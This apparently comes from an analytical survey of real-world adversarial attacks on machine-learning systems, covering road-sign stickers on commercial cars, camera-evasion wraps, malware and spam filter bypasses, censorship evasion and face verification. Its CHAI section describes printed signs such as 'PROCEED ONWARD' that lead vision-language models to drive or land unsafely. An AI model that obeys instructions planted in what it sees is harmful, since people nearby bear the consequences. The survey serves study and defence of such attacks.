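The researchers tested the attack on four road-sign classifiers, using 265 images of 53 types of sign. The attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label. In digital tests, the highest success rate during training was between 80% and 92%, depending on the classifier. The researchers then printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, and cropped the photographs. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time on the classifier it was designed for, and 43.3% to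 51.7% of the time on the other three. The rates for those three may be somewhat high, because the researchers chose what to print partly by how well it had fooled other classifiers in the digital tests.

The success rate fell as the camera moved back. Even the longest distance tested was short by road standards, because a sign printed 20 cm wide and photographed from 1.5 metres looks about as large as a 76 cm sign at just under 6 metres. As in the first stop-sign study, the attacks targeted classifiers that label cropped images of signs. Ji and colleagues left detectors for future work.

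They also haven't shown that drivers would overlook the ring. They measured its visibility with image-similarity formulas rather than human observers. They penalized average colour differences only above 12, on a scale where they describe 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable.

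## Do physical attacks work on commercial cars and cameras?

Most published sticker attacks have failed on production cars, but a few worked every time on one car model. Few tests have been done, because car makers keep their software secret and each trial requires driving past a printed sign.

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and software that detects road signs in its images. The car shows the driver the speed limit or a stop-sign symbol, and some cars, including Teslas, can also react to signs automatically. A hiding attack is meant to keep the symbol off the display, while an appearing attack is meant to put one there when the road has no such sign.

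### Thirty combinations on four car models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large-scale test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, drawn from a list of five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. Car 1 recognizes only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognize only speed limits, and car 2 recognizes both.

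The researchers focused on hiding attacks and chose three that had already worked on detectors other than the ones they were designed for: Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on detectors, an attack by Zhao and colleagues (2019), and one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Nobody had published the code, so the researchers rebuilt all three. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the original surrogate models.

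The cars' software was secret, so these were transfer attacks. The researchers optimized each pattern on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five sign functions (two for stop signs and three for the 25 mph limit) gave 30 combinations. They tried each one three times in sunshine on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the stop sign symbol didn't appear before the car passed the sign or, for speed limits, if the display didn't show the new limit as the car passed.

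All the cars recognized the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also recognized the altered sign every time. In the other two, both involving stop signs and car 2, the attack succeeded in all three runs.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
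| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack with the highest published transfer rate never worked, although its designers had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle. The sticker attack had the lowest published rate, but when optimized on Faster R-CNN, it hid the stop sign from car 2 every time. A high transfer rate between research models is therefore a poor predictor of results on a given car. The two columns also measure different things, since the original papers mostly averaged over video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign.

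An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. A few of the 28 failures may therefore be attacks that sometimes work, though it is very unlikely that most are. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars sold with sign recognition in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts every car sold by all five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them.

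### Signs that stay in the car's memory

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly and found that most of the cars store a sign's type and position once they detect it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 treated the sign as still present in every run. Car 2 kept displaying the stop symbol until it had passed the spot. With speed-limit signs, the limit appeared on the display as a car passed. Ordinary object tracking typically stores a detection for no more than three seconds.

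The researchers call this spatial memorization. The design makes sense because a stop sign still applies after a truck has blocked the driver's view of it. It also makes hiding attacks much harder, since a car that detects the sign for one second will display it even if the stickers work for the rest of the approach. Appearing attacks become easier because the false sign has to fool the detector only once.

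Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. If stickers hide the sign 95% of the time at each chance, they hide it for the whole approach with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If a false sign fools the detector only 5% of the time at each chance, the probability that it gets into the car's memory is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

These figures are simplified because they treat the chance of success in each camera picture as independent. Successive pictures are nearly identical, so stickers that work in one will usually work in the next. This makes hiding an object easier, and making one appear harder, than the figures suggest. The success rate also changes with distance.

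### A success rate for the whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned the same idea into two measures that other researchers can calculate without a car. Let d be the distance at which the detector first recognizes an unaltered sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest detection time that puts a sign into memory. The car then has about m = d/(vt) separate chances to memorize the sign. Researchers divide the distance d into n stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, f₁ to fₙ. For hiding attacks, the success rate over the whole approach is

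SysHA = ( f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ )^(m/n).

For appearing attacks, it is

SysAA = 1 − [ (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ) ]^(m/n).

The number of stretches measured usually differs from the number of chances, and the exponent adjusts for this. The formulas still assume that the chances are independent.

With full access to the detector, the rebuilt sticker attack hid a stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres and 99.9% at 20 to 25 metres. In the four closer ranges, the rates were 65.4%, 23.8%, 10.0% and 41.8%. The average across all six distance ranges was 56.8%, but at 30 mph the system-level success rate (SysHA) is only 15% if the car needs a full second to memorize the sign, and 2% if it needs half a second.

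The researchers don't know the exact value of t, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The table compares the results with the usual average over frames. The transfer columns are averages over six detectors that the attacks were not designed for.

| Attack | White-box, frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
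| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Surprisingly, two of the attacks have a higher SysHA as transfer attacks than as white-box attacks. The white-box version of the 2022 attack worked in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and one such low rate is enough to make the product of the success rates across distances low. An attacker who wants to hide a sign would therefore do better to raise the success rate at the worst distance than to raise the average.

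The new measures also reverse some comparisons. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack did better than their appearing attack when measured by frames. Over the car's whole approach, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6% of the time with full access and 64.2% as a transfer attack, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding. They also proposed placing one pattern inside another, the inner for short distances and the outer for long ones. This raised the average over frames by 22 percentage points, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

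Memorization of signs can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. Car 1 did not memorize signs, yet all six attacks on it failed, so at least those failures must have occurred because the attacks did not transfer. Car 2 did memorize signs, and it was the only car that any attack fooled. Wang and colleagues say only that memorization might be one major factor. The low test speed may also have contributed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars in the test had far more time to detect the sign than they would have on a road.

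The prediction that appearing attacks should be easier remains untested on these four cars. The outcome of attacks that turn one sign into another is harder to predict. If a car stores the correct speed limit and then detects a false one, the outcome depends on whether the later detection replaces the earlier one.

The researchers reported their findings to all four manufacturers and told the maker of car 2 about the two successful attacks. They don't describe a fix. Because they have kept the results anonymous, people who own one of the five models can't tell whether stickers would keep their car from detecting a stop sign.

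### Earlier tests on single cars

Five years earlier, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reported a much higher success rate. The researchers, who worked for the car-technology company Harman, tested speed-limit signs on one unnamed production car. About 40% of the altered signs they printed fooled it.

To choose those signs, the researchers first used their own classifiers to make about 1,500 altered signs, limiting the changes to shades of grey so that they would look like wear or sun damage. They showed these on a television instead of printing them all, and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45° to the side. A separate classifier then labelled the photographs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it recognized the original, and the researchers hand-picked signs from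 this group to print.

The researchers placed the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h, reading the car's output from its internal network. Signs that worked did so on almost every lap. Some made the car report the speed the researchers had chosen, and others made the sign-recognition system freeze for about a minute. The researchers hadn't designed the signs to cause a freeze, and they couldn't find the reason for it without access to the software.

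The 40% is therefore the success rate for signs that had already passed a difficult test, and it isn't comparable with the 6.67% on the four cars. The two teams also defined success differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a failure if the car didn't react to it, which is the goal of a hiding attack.

Their method resembles what a determined attacker might do. If she can rent the same model as her victim drives, she can try many patterns and keep one that works, so the average success rate across patterns matters little to her. An attacker with car 2 and the six stop-sign patterns would have found two that worked every time. Affecting whichever cars happen to pass is much harder, because she can't choose their software.

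Morgulis and colleagues also describe tests that Tencent's Keen Security Lab ran on a Tesla and published in 2019. The lab set off the automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. It also found that the car might miss a heavily blurred lane marking, and that stickers on the road could create a false lane. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the lab had not yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions.

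### Stripes and the measurement of distance

Cars and robots also use cameras to measure how far away things are, and an error there can matter as much as a missed sign. A stereo system has two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. Nearby points shift more:

distance = (focal length × gap between the cameras) / shift.

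If the cameras are 12 cm apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the distance in metres is 120 divided by the shift in pixels. The back of a car 10 metres ahead therefore shifts by 12 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, each stripe looks like its neighbours, so shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels match about equally well. These correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, so software that picks the wrong match will place the car 5 metres too far away or 2.5 metres too near.

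The University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described an attack in which a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then measured part of that vehicle as closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, and a small pattern in the right place could be enough to cause it. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, traditional algorithms and AI models.

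Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attack. Rampazzi's team changed the traditional software to recognize repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models. They tested their approach in simulation and with a real vehicle at the university's test site. The press release doesn't name a production car model or include success rates. The team will present the full study in November 2026.

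*DepthVanish* (2025) describes the same ambiguity between matches, but reports that a simple repeated patch had almost no effect. The software estimated that the patch was 7.1 metres away, when it was actually 7. The software may have used the edges of the patch and its surroundings to find the right match. Earlier attacks had spread repeated noise over the whole picture, which isn't practical on a road. Researchers therefore already knew about the weakness, although the University of Florida calls it "previously overlooked".

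### The patterned car at Def Con

Bill Swearingen, a security professional, wants to stop roadside cameras from recognizing vehicles. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, he and the car-video company Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris past a camera made by Flock. They had covered the car in a high-contrast pattern from his noRecognition project. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026), the camera recorded the Yaris, but the software didn't classify it as a car.

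Flock's cameras read number plates, and the company says they can also identify a vehicle by its make, model, colour, damage, roof rack and other details. If the software fails to detect the vehicle, it can't record those details for a later search. But a person watching the video can still see the vehicle's make and any bright pattern on it.

One public test is too little evidence for Swearingen's claim to TechCrunch, reported by TechSpot, that the test had proved the pattern effective. A camera may occasionally miss an ordinary car, so a convincing test would need many passes by the same car with and without the pattern. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* (2026) notes that the project hadn't released the full video or the camera's raw logs, and that nobody had independently checked the result. Swearingen also has a commercial interest, since he sells patterned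 clothing through a Kickstarter campaign that had raised more than $40,000 against a $5,000 goal.

The project's larger set of tests is digital. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* (2026) reports 31.7 million trials on 11 targets, with simulated printing and filming. These were white-box tests, with full access to the models' weights, so they don't show what happens on a camera whose software is secret. The best pattern against a detector extracted from a real camera avoided detection in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). On YOLOv5, an openly available detector, the figure was 90%.

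The calculation is the same as for hidden road signs. If a camera takes five pictures of a passing car and needs to detect it in only one, a pattern that works 61.7% of the time would hide the car in all five about 9% of the time, assuming the pictures are independent. The real chance could be much higher, because the pictures are similar and a pattern that works in one may work in all of them.

Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tested but was still looking for one pattern that works on many at once. A driver who passes several makes of camera would need such a pattern. According to Centrum.cz, Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns secret because camera operators could use them to retrain their models.

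### Signs whose words a model obeys

A sign can also mislead a machine that reads it correctly. Some experimental robots and driving systems use a vision-language model to decide what to do next, and the model may treat words in the scene as an instruction. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed printed signs to exploit this, including one that read "PROCEED ONWARD".

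Using a sign with written instructions is a prompting attack rather than evasion, because the model recognizes the words correctly and follows them. In one test, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe.

The attacker needs to query the model and know its task and standing instructions, but she doesn't need its parameters. She lists possible phrases, then searches for the phrase and colours that work best over a set of pictures. The choice of words matters most. In a drone-landing task with GPT-4o, attacks with poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even with optimized colours. Attacks with well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.75% in optimized ones.

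Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks on sets of images, adding the signs digitally. A drone had to choose an empty rooftop to land on instead of a crowded one, a driving system called DriveLM had to choose a safe action, and a drone tracker called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car. They also ran the landing task in AirSim, a flight simulator. They tested printed signs physically by placing them in front of a small robot car that should have stopped because another robot was blocking its way. The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

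| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Police-car tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

None of these systems was a production car, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The results for InternVL, a smaller open model, also overstate the effect of the attacker's sign. In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

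The tracking task is closer to ordinary evasion than the others. The attacker put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, and the model identified it as the police car. The words were not a command, and the car was still a civilian one.

GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL on every task in the table. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference on new pictures to GPT-4o's better text recognition. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in their driving examples, so an attacker could use a language that few people nearby can read.

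## How are malware, spam and face-recognition systems evaded?

Criminals mostly evade security classifiers with simple methods, such as adding harmless text to a malicious file or showing a face-recognition system a video. Researchers have shown that optimised attacks also work on commercial products, but there are very few public records of criminals using them.

An attacker who alters malware has more freedom than one who alters a photograph, because the photograph must still look the same to a person, while the malware only has to work. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does harm. A small perturbation budget (a limit on how much an attack may change the file) is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack on a malware detector is realistic.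 It is mainly useful for comparing how fragile different detectors are.

### Malware: raw bytes and computed features

Some malware detectors read a file's raw bytes. A neural network turns each byte, a number from 0 to 255, into an embedding, much as a text classifier does with a word. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can use the gradient to rank possible replacement bytes.

Other detectors take the file apart and compute features such as the length of each part, the system functions the file calls and the readable text it contains. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, notes that gradients are still useful against these detectors if the attacker can build a file with the required features.

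To keep a malware file working, attackers usually add material or change only parts that have no effect when it runs. These changes may not affect a detector if none of the features it computes depend on them. But some features, like the amount of readable text, are very easy to change.

### The Cylance bypass

The best-known attack on a commercial malware detector exploited the features that the detector computes from a file, and needed no gradients. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced a way to evade CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product. They found that its model was biased in favour of a popular video game. According to SC Media, the bias arose because Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to stop the product from flagging them by mistake. When the researchers added text from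 the game's main program to a malicious file, the file's score improved enough to avoid detection.

Harmless additions to a file can outweigh its malicious content in a detector's score. Suppose a detector scores a file partly by the share of its text strings that also occur in trusted programs. A malicious file has 200 strings, of which 10 (5%) occur in trusted programs. If its author adds 600 strings from a trusted game, the share rises to 610 out of 800, or 76%. By this measure the file now resembles a trusted program, although all the malicious code is still there.

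Skylight's method worked on all the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Ashkenazy said the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week in total. The researchers published without first warning the vendor. Zini told SecurityWeek that they considered the method a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and had never intended to publish the details needed to use it.

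The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), confirmed the problem within days but denied that the bypass was universal, saying it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. By 21 July it had corrected its cloud-based scoring, and it promised new software for customers' computers within a few days. If the vendor is right, Skylight's figures measure how often the file scorer failed, and attacks on a fully protected company may succeed less often.

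Cylance said it had added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, quoted this description and thought the fix should stop the particular strings Skylight had used and make similar ones harder to find. It didn't expect an easy solution to the underlying weakness, which it considered common to machine-learning algorithms. Cylance also wrote that its models need periodic retraining and that attackers would keep looking for new weaknesses.

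*Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* (2023), an entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID, classifies the case as an adversarial example. This is reasonable because the researchers altered the files on purpose and the files were still malware. The entry is based on a case study in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE.

### A file-type model in Gmail

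Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, a model that reads raw bytes. Google had published the model and also used it in Gmail to identify the file types of attachments. Gmail can then send them to scanners that specialise in those types, which check for malware. Running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. If Magika mislabels a malicious PDF, Gmail may send it to the wrong scanner, which is less likely to detect it.

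Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file: the first 512, the middle 512 and the last 512. At the time, Gmail used the parameters Google had published, so the researchers could run a white-box attack on a production system. They used gradients to choose which bytes to change. In their more realistic tests, they changed only parts such as comments and descriptive text, so that every file still worked.

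| Attack | Bytes changed | Files mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, any byte | 5 | 90% |
| Published model, file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained model, attacked through one surrogate | 10 | 35% |
| Defended Gmail model, attacker with large resources | 50 | 20% |

These figures are the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that would have got through Gmail. The only test of the whole system was a demonstration in which Gmail delivered one altered malicious PDF to another of the researchers' accounts. They had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't already detect, and they also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks. The changes this required could stop some recipients' computers from opening the file normally.

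The third row shows what happens if the defender retrains the model and keeps the new parameters secret. This helps, but an attacker who trains several surrogates can recover most of the lost success rate. The last row gives the result for a stronger defence that the researchers developed and Google then deployed in Gmail. They aimed only to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system, not to eliminate adversarial examples.

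### Spam and phishing emails

A spam filter classifies a message using its words and often information about its sender and links. A spammer who alters the message to evade the filter must still persuade the reader and keep any links working.

Simple edits don't always succeed. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to recognize spam in text messages. They then altered a few spam messages by replacing some letters with digits, inserting extra spaces and adding a polite phrase at the end. None of the messages changed from spam to legitimate. They chose these edits beforehand and didn't search for better ones, so the test doesn't show that the filter could resist a determined attacker. The filter also missed 5 of the 71 unaltered spam messages in its test set, so a spammer who sends many different messages can expect some to get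 through without attacking the model.

An attacker can do more if the filter reveals its scores. In 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that an email-protection product from Proofpoint included its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. They trained a surrogate model on these scores and used it to find which words improved or worsened a score. An attacker could use that information in a transfer attack, writing emails that the real product would rate more favourably.

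Attackers can also write a new message instead of altering an old one. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that automated spear phishing, which targets particular people, got past nearly all commercial and academic detectors of phishing emails. A perturbation budget doesn't apply to a new message because there is no original to compare it with. *PiMRef* proposes a detector that looks for false claims about the sender's identity, such as a claim to come from a well-known company, because these remain false however the message is worded.

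### Phishing pages and altered logos

Phishing website detectors may examine a page's address, code or appearance. Detectors that use appearance compare the page's logo and layout with those of well-known brands. A page that looks like Facebook's login form but has a different address is probably fraudulent. The attacker therefore wants a logo that looks right to a person but doesn't match the detector's stored copy.

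*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) shows a real phishing page that did this by writing "FACEBOOK" in capitals and a different font. Many visitors would probably accept the change, since few people remember a logo exactly. The study also found that some visual detectors do notably worse on real phishing pages than on the collections researchers usually test them on.

Accepting looser matches would catch more of these pages but also block more genuine ones. Companies generally tune their detectors to keep false alarms rare, which lets many phishing pages through. Attackers can also use cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to automated scanners and the fraudulent one only to people. Cloaking doesn't involve an adversarial example, because the classifier correctly classifies the page it receives.

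### Network traffic

Encryption hides the contents of a connection but not the size, direction and timing of its packets, the small units in which computers send data. A classifier can use these to distinguish a voice call from a video stream, often after only a few packets. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studied how to evade such classifiers when a government uses them for censorship. The attacker here wants to use a blocked application, and succeeds if the censor's classifier labels its traffic as coming from a particular allowed application.

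NetGuise works on a connection that passes through a relay outside the censor's reach, with software at both ends. It can make packets larger or send them later, but can't shrink, add, remove or reorder them. By default, it adds at most 30% to the amount of data and 50% to the time taken. A neural network chooses the padding and delay for each of the first 30 packets. To guide the network, NetGuise picks an example of the allowed application's traffic that the blocked traffic could be made to resemble only by adding padding and delay. NetGuise trains the network using surrogate classifiers and never queries the censor's.

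Wu and colleagues tested NetGuise in two ways. In one test, it had access to all 30 packets before altering the first. In the other, it processed each packet without access to later ones, as it would on a live connection.

| Traffic | All packets known | Packet by packet |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual private network | 82.0% | 33.2% |
| Mobile apps | 81.8% | 5.6% |

The left column is an upper limit, and the right column is more relevant to actual use. If any wrong label counts as a success, NetGuise's packet-by-packet rate was 56.3% on the private-network connections and 41.9% on the mobile ones. That may be enough if the censor blocks only a short list of applications.

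The altered traffic doesn't have to look like typical traffic from the allowed application. In one test, Wu and colleagues disguised connections with an average packet size of 218 bytes as video streams, whose packets averaged 685 bytes. Padding added 28.5%, raising the average to only about 280 bytes, yet the attack succeeded 85.8% of the time when all packets were known. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the altered packet sizes closely followed those of real streams.

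The researchers then let the censor adapt by retraining its classifier in each round on the original data plus an equal number of altered connections from the latest attack, all correctly labelled. NetGuise then retrained too. The table shows attack success rates on private-network traffic, again with all packets known. PANTS-BB was the most successful of the older attacks.

| Attack | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
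|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise, chosen label | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| NetGuise, any wrong label | 90.2% | 72.5% | 63.8% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| PANTS-BB, chosen label | 61.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 17.8% |

The censor gained less in each round. Wu and colleagues argue that it could catch the remaining connections only by drawing its decision boundary more tightly, which would risk blocking more legitimate traffic. They didn't measure how much more, but it could be a lot because there are usually so many legitimate connections. Suppose a censor checks a million connections a day, and 10,000 of them belong to a blocked application. If retraining raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, the censor would block 9,900 legitimate connections a day instead of 990, almost as many as the 10,000 it wants to block.

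The censor can also wait for more packets. NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% with 30 packets to 43.6% with 50 and 26.1% with 100, and accuracy on unaltered traffic did not drop. But NetGuise altered only the first 30 packets in this test, and an attacker who also altered later ones would probably do better.

Ignoring the features that NetGuise can change is more effective but reduces the classifier's performance much more. A classifier that used only packet direction cut NetGuise's success rate to 2.7%. On unaltered traffic, its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false detections, dropped from 97.2% to 41.5%.

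A censor might not need to do either. The way a program sets up its encryption often identifies it, and NetGuise doesn't change this. Traffic that resembles a video stream but begins like another application's could therefore look suspicious. Wu and colleagues didn't test a censor that checks for this mismatch.

### Face verification

A face-verification system decides whether two pictures show the same person, for example a selfie and a passport photo. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system accepts the match if the two lists are close enough. Many systems also have a liveness check, meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera.

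Optimised patterns, such as those printed on eyeglass frames, target the step where a face-recognition system compares faces. They change the numbers the system computes from the wearer's face so that those numbers match someone else's. The altered input is an adversarial example because the wearer is still the same person.

Lifelike masks and replayed videos show the system the victim's face, so the comparison correctly finds a match, but the liveness check fails to catch the deception. The same is true of a deepfake, a synthetic video of the victim, which an attacker can play in front of the camera or feed directly to the software in place of the camera's picture. Better resistance to adversarial examples would do little against any of these methods.

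Two frauds in the ATLAS catalogue used video and forged documents, not optimised patterns. In China, two people turned photographs of other people's faces into video and used modified phones to feed it to a government tax system. They issued fake invoices worth more than $70 million. In the United States, a man claimed unemployment benefits under other people's names, using forged driving licences that carried photographs of himself in wigs. The verification system correctly matched his selfies to these photographs. Two cases are too few to show how common each method is.

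### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry argued that real attackers typically use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The paper followed a seminar at which people from industry had remarked that "real attackers guess".

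The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The database now includes the Cylance bypass, but that attack was carried out by researchers, who did not use gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. Screenshots of 100 evasive pages accompany their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

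This sample shows that old tricks still work, but it is poorly suited to finding optimised attacks because it contains only pages near the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues assumed that a sensible attacker would push the score as far as possible towards "legitimate". The detector confidently accepts pages made this way, so nobody sends them to an expert. It may also be impossible to tell from a finished page whether the attacker guessed the changes or calculated them.

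Another case study concerned Facebook's spam detection, which combines machine learning with other methods in several layers, so fooling one model isn't enough to evade it. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change worked.

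Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise. The researchers concluded that the number of queries is a poor measure of the resources an attack takes, because it leaves out the attacker's time. They found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, of which only 3 gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

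These observations show that simple methods are common and often sufficient, but they don't establish the title's broader claim that no attacker uses gradients. The team acknowledges this in its slides: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Work on network intrusion detection is also mostly skeptical that evasion attacks are practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that earlier assessments of practicality overlooked how modern models change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and aren't supposed to be able to query it. It repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it doesn't report a new search for such evidence.

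NetGuise weakens the argument about access because it computes gradients on its own surrogate models, so it needs neither the target's gradients nor any queries. However, Wu and colleagues haven't tested it on intrusion detectors, and its low success rate on mobile traffic shows that it is much less effective when it has to work packet by packet.

Nasr and colleagues agree that very few real attackers have used gradients to harm a production system, for the usual reason that there is almost always an easier way, but they present Gmail as an exception. Evading a specialised malware scanner normally takes laborious work to hide what a file does, whereas standard attack methods were enough to mislead Magika. Google had published the parameters, so the attacker didn't need a surrogate model.

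This shows that an attacker could have had a practical reason to compute gradients, but not that anyone did or that gradients were essential. Most common file formats have room for well over 1,000 bytes of harmless changes near the beginning, so an attacker didn't need to limit the changes to 13 bytes and might have succeeded with a cruder method.

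## Can loan applicants and payment fraudsters evade financial models?

Anyone who can edit the finished record that a financial model receives can usually make the model predict wrongly. Loan applicants and payment fraudsters have less freedom, because they control only some of the fields and the lender or bank can check many of those. Published attacks don't always stay within these limits.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an attack with a record from German Credit, a public dataset of loan applications. The table lists the fields that the attack changes. Five others, including credit history and housing, stay the same.

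| Field | Original record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 24 months | 31.3 months |
| Amount | 2,384 marks | 4,606 marks |
| Age | 64 | 58.6 |
| Prediction | No default | Default |

They describe the changes as minor and realistic, but nobody could submit this application. The applicant can't become five years younger, and the lender can check her age against an identity document. The dataset records durations in whole months, so 31.3 isn't a valid entry. The loan also nearly doubles, and the monthly repayment, ignoring interest, rises from 99 to 147 marks. The prediction of default may therefore be correct, in which case the altered record isn't an adversarial example.

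The attacks in *TabAttackBench* are untargeted, so any changed prediction counts as a success, even one that turns a loan approval into a refusal. An applicant would have no reason to submit an input altered in that way, since they gain only when the model wrongly approves them.

### How an attack can follow the rules

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules for a valid record into four types:

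- **Mutability:** which fields the attacker can change.
- **Type:** whether a field holds a whole number, a fraction or a category.
- **Range:** the lowest and highest values a field can take.
- **Relations:** how fields depend on each other. For example, an applicant's open credit accounts can't outnumber her total accounts.

An attack can enforce the first three types directly. It sets the gradient to zero for every field the attacker can't change and clips values to their allowed range. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, rounds whole-number fields towards their original values so that rounding never pushes a field out of range. In the German example, 31.3 months would become 31, and the age would stay at 64.

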